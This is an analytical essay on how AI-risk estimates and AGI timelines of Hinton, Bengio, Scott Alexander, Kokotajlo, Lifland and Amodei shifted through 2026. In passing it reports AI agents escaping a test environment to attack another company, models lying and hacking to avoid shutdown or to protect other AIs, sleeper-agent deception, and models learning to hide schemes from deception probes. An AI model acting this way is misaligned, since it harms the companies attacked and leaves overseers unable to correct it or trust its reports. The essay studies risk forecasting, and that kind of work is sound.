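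In October 2026 Hinton still argued from a 10 percent risk, although he spoke of less time than ever. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong and that his 10 to 20 percent was "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton told the *Guardian* he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing out a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. He also said that people had only a couple of years to adapt to the arrival of "alien beings", and that rogue agents had now learned to talk to each other, which others had dismissed as science fiction a few years earlier. By this time he had seen agents break out of OpenAI's test environment and attack another company.

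Hinton calls his stated risk estimate a wild guess and uses it mainly to show that the danger is too large to ignore. Because 10 percent shows that as well as 30, he doesn't have to revise the estimate with each new model. The steady range is therefore weak evidence that his private estimate stayed level, but there is no good evidence that it rose.

### Bengio's 20 percent

Bengio's figure is better sourced than Hinton's. He told the Australian broadcaster ABC in July 2023, "I got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic." Unlike Hinton, he also explained how he reached his figure. According to a note in Wikipedia, two of his assumptions were a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within ten years and a better than even chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale.

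These closely resemble the terms of a formula that he published the same year. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, invited experts to estimate four probabilities and combine them:

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

A is the event that within ten years people know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. B is that somebody deliberately gives such an AI a catastrophic goal. C is that somebody's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself. D is that existing defences protect humanity anyway. The expression in the middle is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. All four probabilities, and therefore the result, assume that society makes no relevant change to its rules. Bengio's use of "catastrophic" covers severe damage to human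 rights and democracy as well as extinction.

Because A has a ten-year limit, a shorter timeline should raise this estimate. If Bengio had become certain that superhuman AI would arrive within the decade and changed nothing else, his estimate would have doubled from 20 to 40 percent.

In the same FAQ, Bengio wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had cut his expected wait for superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. This is a well-documented case of new technology changing a leading scientist's timeline, but it belongs to the first wave of alarm and doesn't show whether reasoning models and agents shortened his timeline again after 2024.

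Bengio was still very worried in October 2025, when he told the *Wall Street Journal* that machines much smarter than people, with their own preservation goals, would be like a competitor to humanity. He said that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. He expected major risks in five to ten years, possibly sooner, which is compatible with the range of 2028 to 2043 in his FAQ. This forecast didn't include a percentage to compare with his 20 percent estimate.

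On 12 May 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) appeared to report a new warning from Bengio that extinction was possible within ten years. The article is an updated version of one from 1 October 2025 and uses the quotations from the *Journal* interview. Anyone following the headlines would have seen Bengio turn hopeful in January and fearful again in May, although he made the fearful remarks before the hopeful ones.

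### Scientist AI as a reason for lower risk

In January 2026 Bengio said that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that three years earlier he had felt desperate because he had no idea how anybody could fix the problem, but that he was now very confident that people could build AI systems without hidden goals. He credited the research he had been leading on a design he calls Scientist AI at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025.

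Companies train today's leading models to achieve goals, such as completing a task or pleasing a user. Bengio thinks the danger comes from this. Misleading people or avoiding shutdown can help a system achieve its goal, so it may learn to deceive and to resist being switched off even if nobody asked for either. Developers would train a Scientist AI only to make honest predictions, giving probabilities for what is true and what would happen if somebody did a certain thing. It would have no goals in the world, would not act on its answers, and would have no preference about what people did with them.

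Such a system could still be useful for research, and it could supervise agents that do have goals. For instance, the Scientist AI might estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and people could block the action if the risk was too high. Bengio hopes to use this honest system as the basis for more capable ones.

The table below uses his formula to show how the proposal could affect a risk estimate. The first row uses his 50 percent for A and reproduces his total of about 20 percent. The other numbers are invented.

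| Case | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | P(D) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| AI arrives sooner | 90% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 37% |
| Sooner, with Scientist AI also strengthening defences | 90% | 30% | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| Sooner, with no misaligned systems at all | 90% | 30% | 0% | 20% | 22% |

In the third row, a much shorter timeline goes with a lower risk because Scientist AI makes misalignment rarer and helps people defend themselves. So Bengio could, without contradicting himself, expect superhuman AI sooner than he did in 2023 and be less worried. The last row shows the limit of a technical fix: even if nobody ever built a misaligned system, deliberate misuse would keep the total risk above its starting point unless defences improved too. Bengio conceded this when he told Fortune that a safe method could become "a tool of domination" in the wrong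 hands, and LawZero recruited a board of public figures partly to help prevent that.

Even if a safe design is possible, companies may not use it. Bengio himself describes the pressure on them to build agents as irresistible, and his confidence is uncommon among people who work on catastrophic risks. He thinks the work could be done "in a reasonable number of years", before the companies' systems become too powerful, so his optimism depends on his research finishing first. A shorter timeline could leave him too little time. He also did not turn "a big margin" into a new percentage, so his 20 percent may have fallen to 15 or to 5.

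Bengio continued his warnings in an interview on 4 June 2026, published as *AI Scientist Bengio on Engineering Safer Agents* (2026). He described agents that ignore instructions, and models that lie, cheat and hack to avoid being shut down or, more recently, to protect other AIs. He called Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, proof that people can use AI as a weapon. He was also very confident that mathematical guarantees could make AI safe, which he said he would have thought impossible two years earlier. In October he and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack. His optimism doesn't contradict his warnings, because he is warning about the systems that companies are building now and is optimistic about an alternative to them.

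### Why expected progress changes little

Agents improved greatly between Bengio's two statements. He told Fortune that they had "progressed in an exponential way" but that he had expected them to improve, so their progress would not necessarily have raised his estimate.

An event that somebody has already predicted is mostly included in their estimate. Let p be the probability they gave to agents improving, r₁ the risk they see if agents improve, and r₀ the risk if agents do not. Their estimate beforehand is p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀. Once agents have improved, it becomes r₁, which is higher by

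(1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀)

Suppose two people agree that the risk is 22 percent if AI agents become capable and 2 percent if they don't. The first is 90 percent sure that agents will improve, so their overall estimate starts at 20 percent and rises only 2 points when agents do improve. The second thinks this is 30 percent likely, so their estimate starts at 8 percent and rises 14 points. Both end up at 22 percent, but only the second person has visibly raised their estimate.

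The argument applies only to what Bengio had foreseen. He may have expected better agents and still been surprised by how quickly they came, or by models protecting one another, which he called weird. Those surprises would be reasons to change his risk estimate. But he said in June 2026 that people could see hacking coming, because models had been improving on the relevant tests for a year.

Hinton cannot explain a steady estimate this way, because he has said repeatedly that AI, and agents in particular, progressed faster than he expected. By the same logic, he had more reason than Bengio to raise his estimate. But he was surprised mainly by the speed, and an estimate that covers thirty years or "the coming decades" can stay the same even if AI arrives early.

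## Scott Alexander: a lower figure after co-writing AI 2027

In March 2023, Scott Alexander put the chance that AI kills everyone at about a third. By April 2025 he had lowered it to 20 percent, and he repeated that figure in June 2026. Between the first two estimates, he spent months helping to write *AI 2027* with people who thought AGI was very close, so studying short timelines was not enough to raise his estimate.

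The earlier figure comes from the Astral Codex Ten post that also listed other people's estimates. Alexander wrote that his own was "probably around 33%" if someone forced him to give one, and that he went back and forth "more than I can really justify". He was estimating the chance that "we die", and he set no deadline.

Alexander gave the lower figure on 3 April 2025, when he and Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast to launch AI 2027. His P(doom) was "more like 20%", the lowest on the team. He said this was "not p(doom or oligarchy)", and that the 80 percent of futures in which people survive included a lot of very bad ones. Both figures are therefore for extinction at any time, so they are unusually comparable, and they show that his odds of extinction halved from 1:2 to 1:4.

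### What could have lowered it

Alexander began volunteering for the project in October 2024, a month after the o1 preview, according to Astral Codex Ten. His estimate could have fallen at any point in the two years between the March 2023 post and the interview, including before he joined, so the timing doesn't show that working on the scenario lowered it. It may even have been below 20 percent when he started and risen slightly. But his estimate was no higher after reasoning models and six months with the team than it had been before GPT-4.

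*My AI Opinions*, Alexander's June 2026 statement of his views on Astral Codex Ten, does not mention the old 33 percent, so any explanation of why his estimate fell is partly guesswork. In the interview he gave one reason for being "more hopeful than I used to be". AI safety researchers had once expected AGI to grow out of systems that learn by playing against themselves and pursue victory above all, and he said language models were much better than that. However, he had already seen ChatGPT by March 2023, and his post that month remarked on how much GPT could do with so little coherence of purpose, so the 33 percent must already have reflected some of this hope.

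His answer to one worry did change. In 2023 he hoped that millions of AIs as clever as the greatest human scientists would solve alignment before anyone built an AI able to kill everybody. The main objection was that some of these AIs might be "sleeper agents", which pretend to be aligned and hand over a convincing but wrong solution. By 2025 he had a partial reply, which was that even a misaligned AI has a reason to solve alignment for itself, so that its successor will share its goals. It would then have to do the research properly while giving people a fake version, which he thinks is harder to get away with than just doing bad work. This reply makes his 2023 route to safety look more likely and may explain some of the drop in his estimate.

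He may also have given some weight to other forecasters. Readers' comments on a July 2023 Astral Codex Ten post quote his reaction to a forecasting tournament with much lower figures than his: "This study could have been deliberately designed to make me sweat." By 2026 he no longer thought other people's opinions pointed clearly either way. Most alignment specialists were more pessimistic than he was, most ordinary people and ordinary AI experts were less so, and he gave the two groups about equal weight.

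### A timeline that hardly moved

Alexander's case is a weaker test of short timelines than his part in *AI 2027* suggests, because he always expected later dates than the scenario's. He did some of the writing and publicity and takes no credit for the forecast. The work did change his mind about other things, which he listed in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten five days after the interview. The list begins with hacking, which he had come to see as one of the first AI skills that would matter in geopolitics.

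The 2026 statement defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. Alexander gave dates for its arrival and estimated how long several later steps would take. One of these is the "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The definition also requires that the AI be able to survive without people, for instance by running its own power plants and data centres.

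| Step | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| AI clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | under 1 year after AGI | under 4 years | under 10 years |
| AI that could advance technology by a century in one year | under 2 years after AGI | under 10 years | under 50 years |
| Point of no return | under 3 years after AGI | under 10 years | under 50 years |

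All of these assume no nuclear war and no international pause in AI research. In the scenario he thought most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s. In March 2023 he had suggested imagining genius-level AI in the 2030s and "world-killers" in the 2040s. His dates had become earlier by a few years at most, and he wrote that they had not changed since *AI 2027*.

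Alexander's timelines may have changed since. He said he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and preferred the later of its members' dates. By November 2026, all of the group's forecasters gave more than a 25 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Alexander had given 25 percent to a less demanding kind of AGI.

Even a large shift in dates would not necessarily raise Alexander's estimate, because his argument depends on the order in which two kinds of AI arrive. On his account, people are probably safe if AI that can solve alignment comes before AI that can overpower them and they use it well, but they are in much more danger if the order is reversed. Bringing both forward by ten years would not change the order. A shorter interval between them would increase the danger, because there would be less time to use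 the first kind of AI to solve alignment. In 2025 Alexander spoke of "two competing curves", one for progress on alignment and one for loss of control, and said he had no idea of their shape.

### The 2026 estimate in parts

Alexander gave two estimates of how likely the earliest AIs past the point of no return are to want humanity gone. His estimate was 50 percent if companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary business incentives encourage it, and 20 percent given the effort they were actually making. He treats the second estimate as his P(doom).

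His estimate is conditional because it applies only if some AI reaches the point of no return. If he were 90 percent sure that this will ever happen, the unconditional risk would be 18 percent. The condition makes his estimate even less sensitive to dates.

He then considered the futures in which these AIs don't eliminate humanity, and gave a 30 percent chance that something else permanently curtails human potential. The AIs might be partly misaligned, or loyal to a regime with abhorrent values, or a war or an engineered disease might strike on the way to superintelligence. The two figures combine as follows:

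20% + (80% × 30%) = 44%

This broader total is closer to existential catastrophe in the usual sense. Someone who sets it beside the 33 percent of 2023 will conclude that Alexander became more worried by 11 points. Someone who compares the figures for extinction will conclude that he became less worried by 13. The comparison of extinction figures is the sound one. (It isn't perfect, since a disease that killed everyone would fall under the 30 percent.)

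He published no broader total in 2023. If he had also given a 30 percent chance then of some other permanent loss, his total would have been about 53 percent, and the 44 percent would also be a fall. His broader estimate rose only if he put the chance of those other losses below about 16 percent in 2023. He may have done so, since he wrote little in that post about dictators or oligarchs.

### His reasons on each side

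One of Alexander's main reasons for optimism is that current language models are friendly. People used to fear that nobody could teach an AI the full complexity of human values, but language models already seem to have learned what those values are. Companies can also train the models to act on that knowledge, using feedback from another AI that judges their answers. This training covers only a small part of what a model might do, but Alexander takes some comfort from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave worse in general. If bad behaviours are linked in this way, good ones may be too, and a little training in good behaviour could improve how a model behaves in situations the training didn't cover.

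Against this, he notes that human-like values are a tiny fraction of all possible values, and that many current AIs already cheat on their tasks. Training a system to achieve things may also teach it to seek power, whatever else its makers teach it. He is unsure which kind of training will have the stronger effect. At best, he suggests, the AI might resemble a workaholic who still wouldn't murder someone for an extra dollar.

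Alignment research by AI could fail as well. It is partly philosophical, and companies find it easier to train AIs on tasks with plentiful data and clear right answers. But companies are already training models to do machine-learning research, and some of that skill should carry over. Some parts of alignment, such as interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), are also fairly easy to check.

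In the future Alexander thinks most likely, automated researchers as good as the best people arrive in the early 2030s and develop probes that can detect when an AI is deceiving its makers. Companies then train their models against the probes, which sometimes works and sometimes teaches the models to hide their schemes better. The probes eventually succeed, with help from other techniques and a lot of luck. He can easily imagine them failing, but he can also think of many other ways for things to go well, and misalignment would have to persist through all of them. That is roughly why his estimate is 20 percent and not 50. He suspects that he is more hopeful than most people in AI safety because he doesn't understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws.

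Concentration of power accounts for part of the other 24 points. A company or government close to superintelligence would be tempted to make it loyal to a few people, and a country about to lose the race might launch a nuclear attack on the winner. Alexander doubts that a company could manage such a coup, because its chief executive would need the alignment and security staff to stay silent. He compares this to a hospital boss persuading doctors to kill political enemies through deliberate medical errors. A government seems more dangerous to him. Even if a coup succeeded, he expects that most dictators with unlimited wealth and no rivals would have little reason to be cruel.

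Alexander treats reasoning models and agents mostly as bad news. In April 2025 he said that companies were beginning to move from plain language models back to agents trained by reinforcement learning, which would revive the old problems. His estimate was still 20 percent fourteen months later. He had expected the change, so the estimate probably already accounted for much of it.

### A rushed team and a possible pause

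Alexander does think the time available affects the risk. He puts P(doom) 20 percentage points lower with a really good alignment team that has plenty of computing power and years to work than with a mediocre one that its company neglects and rushes. If he thought the two equally likely, an average of 20 percent would mean a 10 percent risk with the good team and 30 percent with the rushed one. A timeline so short that every team had to rush would then raise his estimate by ten points, twice the effect of the hypothetical shorter timeline on Lifland's 2022 figures. But the 20-point difference also reflects the team's quality and computing power, and Alexander didn't say how much of it is due to time alone.

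He also explained why the prospect of a pause had not lowered his estimate. In 2026 he saw a 40 percent chance that the United States and China would agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return. He had first given his 20 percent estimate before he considered a pause realistic. If a pause removed all the danger, that estimate should fall to 60 percent of its old value, or 12 percent.

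Alexander had two reasons for not making that change. First, a pause is more likely in worlds that would have gone well anyway, where AGI comes later and frightening accidents warn people in time, so many of the catastrophes happen in worlds without a pause. Second, a pause mostly postpones the danger, perhaps by centuries, which makes no difference to an estimate without a deadline. He wrote that his real figure was probably a few points above 20 percent without a pause and a few points below 20 percent after allowing for the possibility of one. If those figures are 23 and 18 percent, the risk in worlds with a pause is about 10 or 11 percent, roughly half the risk in worlds without one.

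Alexander guessed that during a thirty-year pause in AI development, biological weapons, nuclear weapons and social decline would each have a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity. Together these risks are almost as high as his estimate of the risk from AI, but he still supports a pause, partly because a much shorter one might be enough.

Alexander rounded both figures to 20 percent because people get annoyed at a number like 18. He also admitted to a possible "over-attachment to a certain number with socially useful properties", such as sounding neither too high nor too low. The second 20 percent is therefore weaker evidence than the first. Rounding could have hidden a change of several points in either direction between April 2025 and June 2026.

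## Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland: expected dates that moved both ways

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of Alexander's co-authors on *AI 2027*, moved their expected dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Neither gave a new P(doom) with these changes, so nobody can check directly whether their risk estimates changed with their dates. Reasoning models did not bring Kokotajlo's date forward. His median was 2027 in December 2022, before GPT-4, and it was still later than 2027 in the summer of 2026.

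### The milestones they forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast dates for several AI milestones, and people often confuse the dates. The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In April 2025 the team used a slightly harder milestone, the superhuman coder. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is stricter than most definitions. Lifland explained in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a superintelligence's lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median human. Kokotajlo used another milestone, the full automation of AI research and development, in a late July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the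 ending*.

The gap between the median dates for two milestones can differ from the median time between them. Lifland's medians for an automated coder and for AGI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years, because either stage (reaching an automated coder, or getting from there to AGI) could turn out to be very long. If each of two stages has a 60 percent chance of taking one year and a 40 percent chance of taking ten, the median for each is one year. But the chance that both are short is only 36 percent, so the median for the total is eleven years.

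### Kokotajlo's dates

Kokotajlo's best-known risk estimate is a 70 percent probability that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, which the *New York Times* reported in June 2024, three months before the o1 preview. His AGI forecasts up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a history of his and Lifland's forecasts.

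| Date of statement | Milestone | Median | Risk figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | AGI | 2029 (stated early that year) | 90% if AGI arrives in 2025–2030, 75% if in the 2030s | Lifland's forum thread; AI Futures Project for the date |
| December 2022 | AGI | 2027 | None | AI Futures Project |
| June 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 70% | *New York Times* |
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 | None | AI Futures Project |
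| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | None | AI Futures Project |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | None | AI Futures Project |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 | None | AI Futures Project |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | None | AI Futures Project |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | None | AI Futures Project |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | None | AI Futures Project |
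| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | None | Inferred from a shift of about 1.5 years |
| July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 | Loss of control "more likely than not" | 80,000 Hours |

Kokotajlo's timeline shortened most before 2023. His answers on a forecasting site implied a median of about 2070 in 2018 and about 2050 in early 2020. By November 2020 he saw an even chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. Some of these older statements word the milestone differently, so they are only roughly comparable. He joined OpenAI in 2022, and by December his median had fallen to 2027. It was still 2027 in January 2025, four months after the o1 preview, and a month later he moved it to 2028.

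The 70 percent was also no higher than his 2022 answers implied. His median date for AGI was 2029 or earlier, so he gave at least even odds that it would arrive before 2030. If he put the risk at 90 percent for AGI arriving before 2030 and at least 50 percent for AGI arriving later, his total was at least 70 percent, ignoring the chance that AGI never arrives.

### Lifland's dates

| Date of statement | Milestone | Median | Risk figure | Source |
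|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2022 | AGI | 2050 | About 50%, any AI catastrophe, no deadline | AI Futures Project; Lifland's forum thread |
| March 2023 | None | None | 35%, AI takeover this century, repeated from 2022 | Alexander's list |
| January 2024 | AGI | 2038 | None | AI Futures Project |
| Mid-2024 | AGI | 2035 | None | AI Futures Project |
| December 2024 | AGI | 2032 | None | AI Futures Project |
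| April 2025 | AGI | 2031 | None | AI Futures Project |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 | None | AI Futures Project |
| July 2025 | AGI | 2033 | None | AI Futures Project |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2035 | None | AI Futures Project |
| January 2026 | AGI | Start of 2035 | None | AI Futures Project |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Early 2032 | None | AI Futures Project |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | None | AI Futures Project |
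| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2033 | None | Inferred from a shift of about 1.5 years |

Lifland's median fell by twelve years between July 2022 and January 2024, again before reasoning models came out. It then fell from 2035 to 2031 around the time of o1 and o3, but was back at 2035 by January 2026.

The AXRP interview with Lifland came out in August 2026, but it must have been recorded before the team's next scenario appeared in July, because he describes that scenario as unfinished. The AGI median he gives in the interview, 2035 or "maybe 2034 soon", may therefore not be a new delay after the April update.

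His only recent risk figure, also from AXRP, is for a narrower question. He put the chance that a misaligned AI in control of the world would kill everyone at under 50 percent, and said that many of the *AI 2027* authors had been close to 50 percent when they wrote it. He argued that keeping people alive would take very little of such an AI's resources, so even a slight concern for them might be enough. If he still put the chance of takeover at 35 percent, his figure for extinction by this route would be below 18 percent.

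### What changed their minds

In February 2025 Kokotajlo said he had moved his date to 2028 mainly because of an argument by Lifland and the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic. They estimated when AI would master a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work. He thought he found the argument convincing because of events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. By November his reason was that things were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

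Lifland had shortened his timeline in December 2024, partly because AI scored higher on that benchmark than he expected and partly because early versions of the team's forecasting model gave earlier dates than he expected. Outside critics then found mistakes in the model. He raised his median to 2033 in July 2025 because of the corrections and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. He raised it again to 2035 after early results from a rebuilt version, the AI Futures Model. So the shifts in both directions came partly from the model rather than from changes in AI.

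Coding agents reversed the trend in early 2026. The AI Futures Project relied most on METR's time horizon, which measures how long a person would need for the coding tasks that an AI can complete by itself. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of this horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which shortens any remaining wait by about a quarter if growth stays exponential. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months. These effect sizes are rough because the team's model allows for growth faster than exponential. The same update cited Claude Code, a coding agent that was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

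The August update hardly changed the dates, but the team now relied less on METR's time horizon, because it is unclear how long a horizon an automated coder would need and people disagree strongly about how much faster than exponentially the horizon will grow. The team instead gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was already making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 100%. He thought this gain doubled every five months and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. Reaching that would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028. Starting with the August update, the team's dates also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

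### The headlines of January 2026

When the new model appeared at the turn of the year, several newspapers reported the later dates as a delay to the end of humanity. The *Guardian* reported in a headline that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". *Inc* wrote that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was now changing his timeline.

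The AI Futures Project objected that its members had never been confident of any AI milestone in 2027. Some articles compared 2027, which had been only the most likely single year, with a new median. The median is later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. The articles also mistook the default forecast on the model's website for Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's settings. Comparing Kokotajlo's old most likely year of 2027 with Lifland's January median of 2035 would suggest a delay of eight years, but Kokotajlo's own median had moved by about two and a half years.

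These corrections are all about dates. The headlines also mistakenly treated the date of AGI's arrival as the date of a catastrophe. Kokotajlo had not said that AI was less likely to end in disaster, and a later date alone need not lower a P(doom) that has no deadline.

### Whether a risk figure could have shown the change

Kokotajlo's P(doom) may not depend on his timeline, or the effect may be too small to show in a round number without a deadline. His conditional risk estimates from 2022 suggest the second explanation, because he thought AGI would be 15 points less dangerous in the 2030s than in the late 2020s. If moving his expected date from 2028 to the end of 2030 shifted 25 points of probability from the late 2020s into the 2030s, his total would have fallen by a quarter of 15, or about four points. Somebody who says "70 percent" in interviews would probably go on saying it after a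 change that small.

A risk estimate with a near deadline would have changed far more. In April 2025 Kokotajlo gave about a 50 percent chance of AGI by mid-2028. Early in 2026, according to AXRP, he gave a 20 percent chance by the end of 2027, and his median at the time, December 2030, suggests about 25 percent by mid-2028. If AGI had a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the catastrophe followed at once, the risk by mid-2028 would have fallen from 45 percent to about 23 percent, then risen again in April 2026. Neither man published such an estimate.

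Lifland's open-ended figure should have moved even less. In his 2022 estimates, the conditional risk fell by only five points from one period to the next, so moving 40 points of probability one period later would have lowered his total by two points. His median has shifted much more since 2022, from 2050 to the early 2030s, which would raise his total from 50 percent to about 55 percent.

The best explanation is that their risk estimates were too coarse and too rarely repeated to show a response to changes in their expected dates. The dates alone can't prove this, because both men may also have changed their minds about how dangerous AGI is. Kokotajlo partly did. He told 80,000 Hours that a year or two earlier he would have said alignment was going better than expected and governance worse, but that now he would say almost the opposite.

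The bad news about alignment was that, during a hacking test at OpenAI, an AI agent used previously unknown software flaws to escape its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a separate company where it thought the answers were stored. Kokotajlo said that nothing in the 2026 chapters of *AI 2027* was as egregious, although models had already shown each part of this behaviour separately. The better news was that the American government seemed more willing to restrain AI companies than he had predicted. He called both changes slight. They push his conditional risk in opposite directions, and "more likely than not" could mean 55, 70 or 90 percent.

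### What Plan A implies about extra years

Kokotajlo's risk estimate does depend heavily on how long people have to work with very capable AI before they build superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario in which they gain more of that time. The team offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it on 9 July as a call to slow everything down. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to prevent it. They make companies publish their research on training AI, let other companies and countries catch up, and allow AI to reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s. They then hold it there until researchers have solved alignment, and superintelligence follows in 2040.

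Kokotajlo thinks a delay of a few months would not be enough, because a misaligned AI that understands its situation may hide the problem until it is too late to fix. Developers would probably have to stop and repeat training several times, and these delays add up. Safer designs may also be slower. Today's models reason largely in text that people can read, and a model that reasoned in a form nobody could read might be five times as efficient. A company in a race would find it hard to give up that efficiency.

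He doubted that human researchers alone could solve alignment even in a decade. But he thought that in that time they might build expert-level AIs that are honest in ordinary conditions, and that vast numbers of those AIs, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could plausibly finish the work in a few years.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the chance of total catastrophe would be something like 15 percent even under Plan A, though his co-authors gave different answers. If he puts the risk without the plan at just over 50 percent, the plan's ten extra years come with a reduction of at least 35 points, or 3.5 points a year. If he puts it at 70 percent, the reduction is 5.5 points a year. In his 2022 estimates, the risk fell by less than two points for each year later that AGI arrived. The difference makes sense, because researchers would have expert-level systems to study and use during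 the years added under Plan A, which they wouldn't have in years added before capable AI exists.

Some of the reduction comes from openness, inspections and cooperation between rivals, which the plan brings in addition to time. Greenblatt (2025) similarly combined time and effort, estimating a takeover risk of 7 percent with a ten-year international slowdown and 75 percent if almost nobody makes an effort.

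The team's tabletop exercises suggest that time alone can achieve little. In about ten of them, players began with a rough agreement between the United States and China, and these games went much better on average than the rest. But in roughly two of those ten, governments restricted computing power without making research public. Alignment advanced little in several years, a new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. A player decides whether the AIs are misaligned, so the games are more a test of the reasoning than of the odds. Extra years could increase the danger if a deal collapsed, because companies would resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. The plan therefore requires governments to be able to destroy any computing capacity added after the deal.

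The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at between 5 and 20 percent. If Kokotajlo's total is still 70 percent and he gives the plan a 10 percent chance, then a 15 percent risk with the plan implies a risk of about 76 percent without it (0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 76 ≈ 70). Raising the plan's chance to 20 percent would lower his total by six points, to 64 percent, compared with the four points from his two-and-a-half-year delay in AGI.

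## Dario Amodei and others who gave higher figures in 2025 and 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a range of 10 to 25 percent in 2023. His answer of 25 percent in September 2025 seemed to be an increase, but by June 2026 he was giving the original range again. Neither his figures nor anyone else's clearly show a second rise, though those of Scott Aaronson and Paul Christiano come close. The best-documented increase is that of a forum author who went from about 3 percent to 17 percent in a year, and whose published arithmetic shows that most of the increase came from a new method.

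### Amodei's 10 to 25 percent

Amodei probably gave the range in an interview of 6 October 2023, The Logan Bartlett Show's *EP 82* (2023), which has a chapter on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Eleven days later, Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quoted him as estimating the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That is broader than extinction, since many people could survive such a catastrophe, and the quotation includes no deadline.

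In September 2025 an interviewer at a conference in Washington asked Amodei for his P(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well".

| Date | Occasion | Event | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Podcast interview | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | 10–25% |
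| September 2025 | Axios conference | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg interview | Collapse of civilisation, in a summary | 10–25% |

Amodei did not say that he had changed his mind, and Axios noted that he had given 25 percent before. If he had privately meant the middle of his range in 2023, moving to the top would be a real change, from odds of roughly 1:5 to 1:3. But his two answers add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for outcomes in between, so he seems to have been dividing the possibilities very roughly for an audience.

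The 2026 interview makes it even less likely that Amodei had raised his estimate. According to the summary published with the transcript of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he reaffirmed his range of 10 to 25 percent and argued that Anthropic lowers the risk more than it raises it. By then Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities. If the 25 percent had been an increase, Amodei must have become less worried again during the nine months in which Anthropic produced Mythos. A much simpler explanation is that he had given only the top of his range.

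In the same interview he said of the dangers he deals with, "it's getting to be a bigger and bigger risk." He could believe that and still give the same range of 10 to 25 percent, because his estimate could double from 12 to 24 percent and stay within it. He also uses numbers loosely. When the interviewer asked whether a year of fast progress had raised his estimate that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, he said it had only ever been "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be", and he may think of the 10 to 25 percent in the same way. He described his whole career as watching a "smooth exponential", so he may, like Bengio, have expected much of the progress that surprised other people.

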